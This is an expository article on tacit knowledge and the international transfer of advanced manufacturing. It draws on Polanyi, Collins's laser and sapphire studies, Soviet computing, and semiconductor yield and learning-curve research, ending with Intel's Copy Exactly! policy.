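# Tacit knowledge and the transfer of advanced manufacturing between countries

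## What tacit knowledge and technology transfer mean

Technology transfer is the passing of know-how from one organisation or country to another. Know-how means the practical ability to design, make, maintain and use a product. Some of it is codified in text, drawings, formulas or code that others can copy without the author's help. It also includes tacit knowledge, which people use when doing something but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Tacit knowledge is a large part of why some countries have had the drawings, samples and even the machines of an advanced industry and still failed to make its products well.

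A country can own a machine without being able to make an equally good one, as the Soviet bloc's experience with IBM computers shows. In 1964 and 1965 the American company IBM announced and began to build the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Several Soviet-bloc countries legally bought small and medium-sized models, with their software, and the bloc also set out to build its own equivalents. In *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, Goodman (1979) judged that this took the bloc as long as it had taken IBM, even though IBM had no finished System/360 to study, and that the results still fell short of IBM's standards of quality and reliability.

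Goodman bases his analysis on a definition of technology as the know-how people need to define, design, build, maintain and use a product, as distinct from the product itself. Selling a computer therefore transfers technology only to the extent that the buyer can learn from it how its makers worked. A manual lists the commands the computer executes, so an engineer who has it can design a different machine that executes the same ones. The engineer can learn much less from the finished circuits about the temperatures and timings used to make them, or about the batches discarded along the way.

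Maintenance and use belong in the definition because acquiring a machine does not ensure that it will run properly. Goodman quotes a Soviet press report on an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that had run an expensive computer for three years in a room without air conditioning. The computer kept overheating, and the institute's machinery ran three hours a day, when the norm was fifteen.

The same distinction arose in criticism of American export controls. According to *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report on technology transfer to the Soviet Union, critics of the rules in force during the 1970s complained that officials focused too much on products and too little on skills, techniques and know-how.

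### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with ordinary skills such as cycling and swimming, which people can perform without being able to say how, or while holding quite a wrong theory of them. *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) quotes his best-known line, from a 1966 book: "we can know more than we can tell".

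There is a written rule for keeping a bicycle upright. A rider who starts to tip must steer through a series of curves. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts the required curvature to a quarter. The rule is correct but almost useless to a learner. According to Tsoukas, this is because a rule guides action only once riders have absorbed it so thoroughly that they no longer think about it, and because staying upright also depends on many details that the rule leaves out.

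Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. Someone driving in a nail attends to the nail while relying on the feel of the hammer in the palm. Polanyi called the awareness of the nail focal and the awareness of the palm subsidiary, and argued that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A pianist stumbles if she starts to watch her fingers. Experts find it hard to report their own methods because they know the details only by relying on them while attending to something else.

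Instructions are therefore never sufficient on their own. Polanyi wrote that however good the teacher is, the pupil has to bridge a gap by his own effort, and if he succeeds he has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. Tsoukas makes a similar point about maps. A map is thoroughly codified, but the traveller still has to work out where on it he is. In the same way, a rival can quickly make a perfect copy of a factory's process manual and still lack the judgement that the factory's staff use to interpret it.

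Polanyi wrote about industry as well as bicycle riding. He co-owned several patents, and *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) describes him as an accomplished industrial technologist before he became known as a philosopher. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he wrote that even the manufacture of cloth or steel involves some "unspecifiable know-how", on which both efficiency and quality depend. He also recalled watching a light-bulb-blowing machine, newly imported into Hungary, fail for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany.

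Writers disagree about whether tacit knowledge can be codified. In an influential 1995 book, the management writers Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi treated it as knowledge that has not yet been made explicit. Tsoukas calls this a misreading of Polanyi, because people display tacit knowledge in what they do and nobody can extract it. Polanyi himself was a little less strict than Tsoukas suggests. He accepted that studies of a worker's motions can identify parts of a skill and may help in training, but he thought such studies were always incomplete because the learner must still find the knack of putting the parts together.

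Manufacturers need to know whether a difficult procedure will stay difficult, and the sociologist Harry Collins is more useful on this question than the philosophers. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on in person but cannot pass on, or at least have not passed on, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. He studied measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the Russian results. The Russian group mentioned in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the supporting thread touched the crystal, but an experimenter in Glasgow could describe the right amount only by saying "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much".

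Such steps do become routine in time, and Collins lists several ways this happens. Researchers meet and show each other what they do. Science advances until people can state what they had been doing by habit. A skill spreads through a whole community without anyone stating it, or somebody builds a turnkey device that makes the skill unnecessary. The turnkey device probably matters most for industry, since it lets a buyer benefit from another firm's know-how without acquiring it.

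### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it tacit. Taber's review of the book, *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013), explains the three kinds and disputes two of them.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because of the relationships between people. Someone keeps a secret or doesn't realise that the other side needs to be told, or the other side doesn't know what to ask. Its holders could write all of it down with a bit more effort. *Technical knowledge* (2012), a blog post, gives the example of a technician who repaired heavy machinery in the field. He knew from his repairs that one part had caused trouble ever since the manufacturer changed its geometry. The engineers, back in Wisconsin, replied that the new version worked fine on paper. The technician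 could have put what he knew into a page of text and a corrected blueprint.

Taber thinks this category does not belong under tacit knowledge, since such knowledge is explicit to the person who has it and everyone else is simply ignorant of it. That seems right philosophically, but it makes little difference to a factory trying to reproduce someone else's product, because the missing fact spoils the part either way. The technician had in fact told the engineers, so even knowledge that can be written on a page helps only if the recipient is willing to act on it.

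Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the nature of the human body and brain. A lathe operator who slows the cut because it sounds and feels wrong is using it, and so is any cyclist. Researchers could in principle write much of this down too, by measuring forces and vibrations, and engineers might then build a controller that does the same job. But a novice who read the written version would still need hours at the lathe to become an operator.

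Collective tacit knowledge is the kind that Collins thinks nobody can write down. He locates it in society rather than in any one person, and ties it to situations where the right way to act depends on the social context. For example, a night crew may have to decide whether a slightly odd reading justifies stopping the production line. The manual gives a limit, but the crew also knows which limits the engineers really insist on, which instrument everyone distrusts and whose worries to take seriously. This knowledge shifts as people and products change, and newcomers pick it up by working there.

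Collins claims that only humans, and no animal or machine, can manage actions of this kind. Taber is unconvinced. If people can detect the cues that show what a situation calls for, then somebody could in principle identify those cues, codify them and program them into a machine. The book's argument does not seem to rule this out. Even if Taber is right, transferring an industry is difficult because the crew has not written its understanding down, and a rival who hires one member gets only part of it.

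### What the receiver brings

A receiver's existing skill determines how much of the offered knowledge it can use. In a 1990 article about firms, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this absorptive capacity and defined it as the ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A company's own research therefore leads to new products and also helps it understand other people's. The reasoning applies fairly well to countries, although a country also has to get the knowledge from the institute that understands it to the factory that needs it.

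Soviet programming before the early 1970s shows how a low capacity to absorb foreign technology limits its use. From the mid-1950s, American and West European computer scientists developed languages that let users write programs in simplified English and ordinary mathematical notation. Soviet specialists read the Western literature, but a good translator program for such a language could take up most of a Soviet computer's memory. Goodman explains that programmers there therefore kept writing mostly in machine language, the numeric or symbolic code built into each model. Goodman expected the Soviet bloc to use foreign technology more effectively as its own capability improved, much the same idea that Cohen and Levinthal published eleven years later.

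### The channels of transfer

Know-how can travel in several ways, and they differ in how much of the tacit part they can carry.

- Documents, such as papers, patents, manuals, drawings and source code. They are cheap to copy and carry codified knowledge only. Technical literature was the main channel into Soviet computing in the early 1950s.
- Samples, meaning finished products to study and take apart. They prove that the thing is possible and show a good deal of the design, but less of the production process.
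- Machines, meaning the production equipment itself. Some of the know-how is already inside them, as in Collins's turnkey devices. The buyer still has to run them, repair them and fit them into a working line.
- People who emigrate, visit or return home. They can bring skills that they could not describe. Their effect can be hard to trace: the Soviet Union took German electronics experts after the Second World War, and Goodman admits that very little is known about their influence.
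- Joint work, for instance a joint venture or a licence that comes with training. Goodman counts joint ventures among the more active mechanisms because they work through personal contact, and finds that Soviet computing hardly used such mechanisms in its early years.
- Suppliers of materials, parts and tools. They may know things that the maker of the final product never learned, so a country that imports a factory without its suppliers may have imported only some of the capability.

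Actual transfers mix these channels, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one transferred the knowledge. For example, the Soviet-bloc countries that bought System/360 computers also got the software and the chance to take part in SHARE, the main association of IBM's users.

### How a chip is made

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, and builds many chips on it side by side, one layer at a time. For each layer, a deposition machine lays a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal, over the wafer. Another machine coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine then shines light through or off a master plate, called a mask, to print the circuit pattern on the resist, usually at reduced size. A developing chemical washes away the resist where the pattern marks it, and a reactive gas or liquid etches away the film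 in those gaps. At some stages the fab also shoots atoms of other elements into the silicon to change how it conducts. An advanced chip needs dozens of patterned layers, each lined up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Its wafer may spend months in the fab and go through a thousand steps or more. Probes then test every chip, and the share that works is called the yield. A fault at almost any step can ruin a chip, and engineers may learn of it only from these tests, weeks after the wafer left the machine that caused it. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a node and names it by a nominal size, such as 7 nm, with smaller sizes for newer nodes. Older lithography machines for advanced chips use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV).

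## Why written instructions are not enough

The transfer of know-how between groups is hard to observe in a fab with a thousand steps. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examined it with a much simpler device, a gas laser that needed perhaps £500 to £2,000 of equipment and was small enough for several to fit in one laboratory room. Physicists who had only read about the laser could not get one to work, although someone who had already built the basic version could make another in a few days.

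### The TEA laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser runs on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Earlier gas lasers had not got much beyond half an atmosphere. Higher pressures are difficult because the electric current has to spread evenly through the gas, but tends to collapse into an arc. The designers used pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent them across the path of the laser beam instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had a TEA laser running early in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of official secrecy.

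In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Two belonged to the government and five were university departments. He found them by asking each for the names of others. To check that he hadn't missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and the literature, and found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

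Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, with access to preprints, internal reports and a growing journal literature. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, often more than once, or had sent or received staff. Collins mapped twelve links through which the useful information travelled, and four of them involved people moving for a longer period, on a fellowship, a student placement or a spell of work. Whom they learned from also mattered. Respondents described two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, both of which failed.

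This is a small study of a new experimental technique, and Collins admits that he chose a field unusually well suited to his argument. He doesn't claim that contact is strictly necessary, since a good laboratory might reinvent the device. One British and one French laboratory were in fact no more than six months behind Origin with a later design.

Some of the knowledge the readers lacked was very simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that the laser needed a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. A circuit diagram shows the connection but not how long it should be, so people working from the diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. This made the lead so long that its inductance, or opposition to quick changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have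 built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

In other cases the people with working lasers did not understand them. One builder had four conflicting theories of how the later design worked. A scientist at Origin realised, only because of his previous experience, that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up. A visitor can therefore inspect everything and still miss an essential detail, because the host cannot point it out.

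The electrodes caused trouble for the opposite reason. The source laboratory supplied their curved shape as a set of equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate, which one British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that sharing the knowledge that rough shapes worked would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The equations were correct, but they did not show how far a builder could depart from them.

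### How much was secrecy?

Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge, so not all of it was tacit. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article shows that you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some hosts showed visitors only part of the apparatus, and others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing. Scientists admitted to this only when Collins pressed them on technical details.

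The British universities hardly cooperated with one another. Several did not know that others were working on the same problem, and they made no new contacts even after Collins told them during interviews. They relied mostly on one government defence laboratory, which he thinks could be generous because it was so far ahead.

It is hard to say how many of the failures were due to secrecy. In 1974 Collins described the early articles as little more than claims to priority, but in 2021 he recalled that the journals had contained very good information. If his 1974 description is right, the readers' failures are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than his 2021 account suggests.

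Better evidence comes from cases where the sender wanted the receiver to succeed. Two of the North American laboratories sold patent rights to Canadian firms and gave them continuing consultancy as well as engineers' drawings, presumably because the drawings were not enough. Around the same time, an unusually detailed article appeared, with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned its authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published his study before he knew whether this laser worked.

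### Five reasons why knowledge fails to pass

Collins's sapphire study, which followed a Glasgow group's attempts to match Russian measurements, gives a more exact account of such failures. The group was measuring Q, which indicates how long a crystal rings. The Russians reported values up to 400 million, while nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million before the summer of 1999. To measure Q, researchers hang the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum and record how its vibration dies away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the measured Q lower than the crystal's true value.

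Collins distinguishes five reasons why a reader may not learn what an expert knows:

- The expert conceals it, or the journal has no room for it. The Russian visitor to Glasgow used a poorer vacuum for exploratory runs, which halved a pumping time of about two and a half hours. Published reports are unlikely to mention this.
- The two sides attend to different things, which Collins calls mismatched salience. Glasgow used threads about as long as those in the gravitational-wave detectors for which it was testing the material. The Russians used very short ones, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. Their book even had a drawing of a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it as schematic.
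- People can show it but cannot put it adequately into words. The Russians had written that the clamp was important. The Glasgow group learned how much care to take over it by watching the visitor make one minute adjustment after another.
- The expert does it without realising that it matters. Collins puts part of the greasing of the thread here. The visitor sometimes greased a silk thread by running it behind his ear. Glasgow copied him, and found by trial and error that only some people had the right kind of skin.
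- Nobody can say how they do it, as with the rules that native speakers follow in forming a sentence. Collins found no transfer of this kind between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the same broad language of science.

So the most philosophically contentious kind of tacit knowledge played no major part in the sapphire case. Most of the obstacles were things the scientists could point to, or even write down, once somebody had noticed them, but noticing them took a long time.

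Personal contact also gave the Glasgow group a reason to persist. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards the Russian spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The group then spent three weeks trying twenty arrangements on a crystal he had left behind, never got above about 20 million, and learned by email that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They kept going because they had seen him work and trusted him. On his next visit, in June 1999, they measured more than 100 million after another week of work. A member of the group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

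The Glasgow group thought it had mainly learned patience. It had tended to accept a value once several runs agreed, whereas the Russian would keep making tiny changes for days. Part of this lesson could go into a paper. Collins suggests that experimenters report how many runs they needed for their first success and how many they still need for a new sample, though he concedes that under current conventions this would look like weakness.

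### Skills that people stop using

A skill that people learn mostly from those who already have it can disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could happen in nuclear weapons design. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, part of their knowledge would be lost. Textbook physics would survive, but anyone starting again would have to reinvent some of the practice.

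The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* points out that the Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American atomic bomb and took longer than the Americans had, although Britain had scientists who had worked on the original and the Soviet Union had a detailed description of it. American designers said in interviews that even very large computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking as people retired.

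The comparison of times is suggestive but imperfect, because the Soviet Union also had to build an industry in a country devastated by war. The countries compared were also doing something for the first time, which may differ from recovering a skill that older colleagues had used and partly recorded.

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, accepts much of this history but draws the weaker conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. He also gives two examples of skills that were later built into ready-to-use equipment. Early builders of cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators, often needed one of the inventor's students from Berkeley, even though his group had published many papers. Industrial users can now buy an accelerator. PCR, a method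 of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

On this account, losing a skill causes delay and expense but does not necessarily end the capability. MacKenzie and Spinardi may hold a similar view, since they claim "uninvention" only in a qualified sense. Ritchie (2023) still uses the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, which includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the processes that would make disarmament harder to reverse. But Dennis's examples suggest that losing a generation of experts matters less where such equipment exists, at least while somebody still makes it.

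### Impossible to write down, or not worth it?

Some economists think tacit knowledge is used to explain too much. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) is a sceptical economist's guide to the concept, and Kimble sets out its argument in detail in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. Cowan, David and Foray accept that some knowledge may be impossible to express, but they set it aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on knowledge that people could express and apparently haven't.

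The economists' main concept is the codebook, an agreed set of terms and rules that people use to interpret a document. A group may seem to have none because its members know it so well that they never open it. An outsider sees skilled people working without a manual and wrongly concludes that their knowledge is tacit. Other groups have never written a codebook because everyone agrees about what to do and no dispute has made one necessary. Whether people write their knowledge down depends on what the economists call "the perceived costs and benefits". The costs can be high, especially in a new field, where people must first develop a vocabulary and then keep revising the text as practice changes.

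The laser fits this quite well. In 1971 few laboratories wanted one and the design was still changing, so a full manual probably wouldn't have been worth writing. A much more detailed article appeared within a few years.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that any discussion of codification must separate knowing facts about the world from having a skill. They also argue that most useful knowledge mixes tacit and codified elements, that it loses some of its original character when codified, and that codification is not always progress. Kimble supports the last point with the example of Xerox, whose early attempts to record its employees' knowledge captured how the company thought the work should be done but left out knowledge from practice that later turned out to be vital.

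The economists seem right that observers call too many things tacit. But people can weigh the costs and benefits of writing something down only if they know there is something to write. The physicists who thought the transformer insignificant didn't know that a sentence about its inductance was needed, so they never decided that it was too expensive to write. The economists could treat the work of finding out what to write as another cost of codification, but then any unwritten knowledge would be, by definition, too costly to write, and no observation could count against the theory.

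There is statistical evidence that documents help a receiver, but this dispute is about whether better documents can replace contact altogether. A useful test would need an author with a strong incentive to explain everything and a competent reader with no other contact. One could give some laboratories an ordinary paper, others a full record with tolerances and failed runs, and others a visit. The full record should do nearly as well as the visit if Cowan and colleagues are right, whereas if Johnson and colleagues are right, a gap should remain that readers can close only by practice or by working with someone who has the skill. The American laboratory that followed the detailed laser article came close to providing such a test, but its telephone call meant that the article was not its only source of help.

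Klein (2016) notes in *Measuring Tacit Knowledge* that studies of this kind are rare. He describes work by David Chan that compares pairs of trainee physicians with similar explicit knowledge but different amounts of experience. This is a good way to measure what experience adds, but it can't settle the dispute by itself, because the more experienced trainee may have learned things that somebody could have written down. By 2007, Balconi, Pozzali and Viale thought the argument had reached an impasse, as they wrote in *The “codification debate” revisited*.

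Whether knowledge is tacit may also depend on the means of recording it. Steinmueller, in *Economics of knowledge codification*, points out that people keep inventing new ways to codify knowledge, which moves the boundary between what is tacit and what they can write down. A photograph of the laser would have shown where to put the capacitor, though Collins thought that an unspoken etiquette in 1971 allowed laboratory visitors to remember what they saw but not to photograph it.

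## How a chip factory learns

A fab has far more of its know-how in writing than the laser builders of 1971 had. Every step has a recipe that sets the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times, and the machines follow it automatically. Yet a new manufacturing process tends to start with a poor yield even when all the recipes are correct. Irwin and Klenow (1994) note in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and that experience can bring that share below 10%.

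### From the first wafers to a good yield

Making chips is difficult partly because it takes so many steps. If a process had 1,000 steps and each succeeded on 99.9% of chips, only about 37% of chips would get through all of them without a fault.

The steps also affect one another. Engineers develop a process in modules, which are groups of steps such as etching or metal deposition, and a module that works well alone may fail when combined with the others. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) write that many steps rest on "art and know-how rather than science" and are hard to repeat on other machines or in other buildings. One company they studied, given the pseudonym Supreme Technologies, tried a process in which about 90% of the steps were new, compared with the usual 50 to 55%, and finished development about a year late.

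Firms could remove more of the faults before starting production, but waiting is expensive. Using data on eight manufacturing processes for 4-megabit memory chips, Appleyard and her co-authors calculated that late entry cost producers more than poor starting yields did, because prices fell so quickly. Firms can therefore earn more by starting production before anyone fully understands the process.

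The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Yield Enhancement* (2003) defines the remaining job as raising the yield from its research level to its mature level. Engineers do this by repeating the same cycle many times. They inspect sample wafers for defects after selected steps, and run final tests to find out which chips failed. The position of the failures can suggest a cause. A ring of dead chips near the edge may come from a film whose thickness the machine controls well only in the middle of the wafer. The engineers then look for something the bad wafers have in common, such as a particular etching machine. Once they have a possible cause, they change one setting for part of a batch and compare the results with the rest of the batch, which they process as usual. If they changed two settings at once and the yield rose, they wouldn't know whether both changes had helped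 or one had made up for damage done by the other.

Some faults come from stray particles, which cleaner air and machines reduce. Others are parametric, meaning that a step has gone outside its physical tolerances, for example by laying a film slightly too thick. Parametric faults are the more serious kind in a new process, because engineers don't yet know how the settings interact.

Engineers write down much of what they learn from the loop. At a second disguised company, Multiplex Electronics, engineers moving a process to a high-volume factory took a large binder containing all the specifications and a section on patterns of failure for troubleshooting. The company evidently didn't expect the binder to be enough, because it also brought engineers and technicians from the receiving factory to the original one for six months to a year, and set up a transfer team of twenty to thirty people.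 Appleyard and her co-authors don't list what these people learned that wasn't in the binder. It presumably included which possible cause to check first, which odd readings to ignore and which plausible ideas had already failed.

### Yield and the cost of a working chip

The simplest yield formula assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random, with the same average density everywhere. If D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of a chip, each chip receives A × D defects on average. The probability that it receives none, which is also the expected yield, is

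Y = exp(−A × D)

A large chip of 4 square centimetres therefore yields about 13.5% at 0.5 defects per square centimetre (exp(−2)) and about 67% at 0.1 (exp(−0.4)).

Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work, so the cost of the bad chips is added to the cost of the good ones. The cost of a working chip is the cost of making any chip, good or bad, divided by the yield. The table is based on an assumed cost of $50 to make each large chip.

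| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 4 cm² chip | Cost per working 4 cm² chip | Yield of a 1 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8% | $2,730 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | $369 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 67% | $75 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 82% | $61 | 95% |

Cutting the defects from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the cost to about a fifth, while halving them to 0.05 saves only another $14, so early learning is worth by far the most. Real producers have faced penalties of similar size. In the simulation by Appleyard and colleagues, poor yield added almost $14 per chip to the costs of one early maker of 4-megabit chips, on top of the $15 each chip cost before yield losses.

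The formula is an approximation. PCB007 Magazine (2024) lists three alternative models in which defects cluster, become denser towards the edge of the wafer, or do both. When defects cluster, the simple formula underestimates the share of working chips for a given average density, because several defects often fall on a chip that a single defect would have ruined.

Yield also depends on what a fab is making, so a higher yield doesn't prove greater skill. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of chip buyers covering 2005 to 2008. All the yields reported for Chinese fabs were above 75%, the survey's top bracket, compared with 89% of the yields reported for Taiwan and 78% of those for the United States. This is probably because China was making mostly older kinds of chip, while Taiwan was making the newest.

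### The learning curve

Economists usually summarise all this with a learning curve, which relates the cost of a unit to the total number made so far:

c(N) = c(1) × N^β

Here c(N) is the cost of the Nth unit and β is a negative number. Each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 2^β, and the learning rate is the percentage fall, 1 − 2^β. At a learning rate of 20%, β is about −0.32 and each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in total output, leave 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original cost.

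Better yield alone could produce a fall of that size, since going from 10% working chips to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth. But the result is very sensitive to the learning rate. At 28%, the figure people in the industry used to quote, ten doublings would leave less than 4% of the original cost. Irwin and Klenow traced that figure to an estimate from American price data for 1964 to 1975 that accounted only for output.

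Their own study used quarterly prices and shipments from 1974 to 1992 for seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. It covered 32 firms that sold these chips on the open market. The economists had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices, each firm's market share and an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. They couldn't rely on prices alone because prices also fall when new competitors squeeze profit margins.

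The estimated learning rate ranged from 10 to 27% for different chips and averaged 20%. Other methods gave a similar average but different rates for some chips. Allowing for a steady trend over time cut the estimate for 1-megabit chips from 18% to about 1%.

### Whose experience counts

Irwin and Klenow did the DRAM study mainly to find out whether firms learn from each other's production. They found that a firm learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as it did when another firm made one. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so in total a firm gained more from others' experience than from its own. Being in the same country made no measurable difference to how much firms learned from each other. Japanese firms learned at the same speed as everyone else, though many Americans at the time believed they learned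 faster.

The data do not show how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed jobs or talked to each other, or firms may have exchanged it in joint ventures. The sample also includes only firms that succeeded in selling DRAMs, so we can't use it to judge how a country without a capable chip industry would have fared.

In a paper first circulated in 2024, Goldberg and colleagues studied a later period and chips other than memory. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which firms that design chips but have no factories reported what they paid foundries, the fabs that make chips for them. The responses gave each foundry's country but not its name, so the economists modeled each country as a single supplier.

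Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on whose experience the model includes. It is 4.5% if a supplier learns only from its own output at the same node, and 12.4% if it also learns from its output at other nodes. Adding the output of other countries raises it to 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 28%. The last increase occurs because latecomers started at lower prices than the pioneers had, and their prices then fell more slowly. At 90 nm, for example, China entered well below Taiwan and Japan. If the model leaves out foreign experience, China's flat prices look like a lack of learning, but in the full model its low starting price reflects what it had already learned from others.

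This interpretation is reasonable, but others are possible. The model accounts for wages and constant subsidies, but it can't rule out extra government payments in the first years of production. Latecomers in several countries show the same pattern, which makes a purely Chinese explanation less likely. Pricing per wafer is another difficulty. Contracts often make the foundry replace wafers only if the yield falls below an agreed minimum, and above that minimum the buyer bears some of the risk. The estimate may therefore miss part of what a fab gains from better yield, and its closeness to the 20% for DRAMs could be partly a coincidence.

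The two studies broadly agree on spillovers. In the later one, a supplier learns about seven times as much from a unit of its own output as from a foreign unit at the same node, but again there are many more foreign units. Goldberg and colleagues add that firms can choose to withhold what they know, so a country that loses access to foreign partners shouldn't expect to benefit in the same way.

Two studies reach different conclusions about whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial effect in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K DRAMs, seven firms entered without having made the earlier chips, while five others left. Goldberg and colleagues found that experience does carry over between nodes, with a unit made at another node counting about 18% as much as one made at the same node. Experience may carry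 over differently for memory and logic chips. Goldberg and colleagues also count all of a country's foundries as one firm, so some of the carry-over they find within firms may be experience passing between firms.

In an article for general readers, *Taiwan, South Korea's model industrial policy*, Goldberg (2024) goes further and describes learning as specific more to the firm than to the node, which would help a company such as Taiwan's TSMC carry its skill to a new plant in Arizona. The 2026 estimates only partly support this. Experience carries over between nodes, but making a unit at the same node yields more than five times as much learning as making one at a different node.

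Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, question the assumption, built into the equations of both other studies, that learning follows from volume. They find that yields improve because of deliberate engineering work, not just because a fab makes more chips. An earlier version of their analysis compared defect densities over time in fabs from several countries. Fabs that put more engineers onto experiments and organised problem-solving improved faster, but this hurt other processes in the same building, which lost those engineers' attention. If this is right, a government that pays a fab to produce more will get less learning than the curve predicts unless the fab also has engineers free to study the failures. Irwin and Klenow allow for this possibility in a footnote, saying that experience may need to be combined with monitoring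 by managers.

Hatch and Mowery also found that some knowledge is lost when a firm moves a process from its development site to its factory, because part of what the engineers learned applied only to the place where they learned it. Performance was better when the firm had a dedicated development fab, when that fab was close to the factory and when both had the same equipment. Knowledge can spread between countries and yet get lost inside a company because a spillover only has to lower a competitor's costs somewhat, whereas a firm moving a process wants the new plant to match the old one immediately.

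### Copy Exactly!

Intel had this problem with its 1-micron generation (a micron is 1,000 nanometres), when it still let factories improve a process while they installed it. Two factories already making other products changed much of the equipment and many of the settings, then needed months of special effort to raise their yields. In effect, each factory had to learn the same things separately. At 0.8 microns, a reliability fault delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match.

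From the 0.5-micron generation, Intel adopted a rule called Copy Exactly! A factory receiving a process had to copy everything that might affect it, including the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Intel's factories even came to have the same paint and floor tiles. The only exceptions were details that were physically impossible to copy, such as the mains voltage in Europe, and changes with an overwhelming benefit. In a talk transcribed in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive recalls being asked whether the 21 staff in the room could vote on the idea, and answering "I have 22 votes". The executive admits that the rule drives many employees nuts, because they think they should be free to tune their own plant.

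Intel copied details it couldn't justify, such as a bend in a pipe, because finding out which ones mattered would have taken more work than copying them. Small details sometimes mattered a great deal: the length of a cooling hose on an electrode once had a catastrophic effect. Suppose a factory makes 20 changes and the yield drops. The engineers have 20 possible causes to test, plus 190 pairs of changes that might be harmless separately but harmful together, and each test can take weeks.

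If something goes wrong in an exact copy, engineers have few differences to check. When a subtle fault appeared in the fine metal wiring of chips at one new site, Intel's engineers went through the short list of exceptions and looked for copying errors. They found two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment showed that the fault came from a typing mistake in a recipe.

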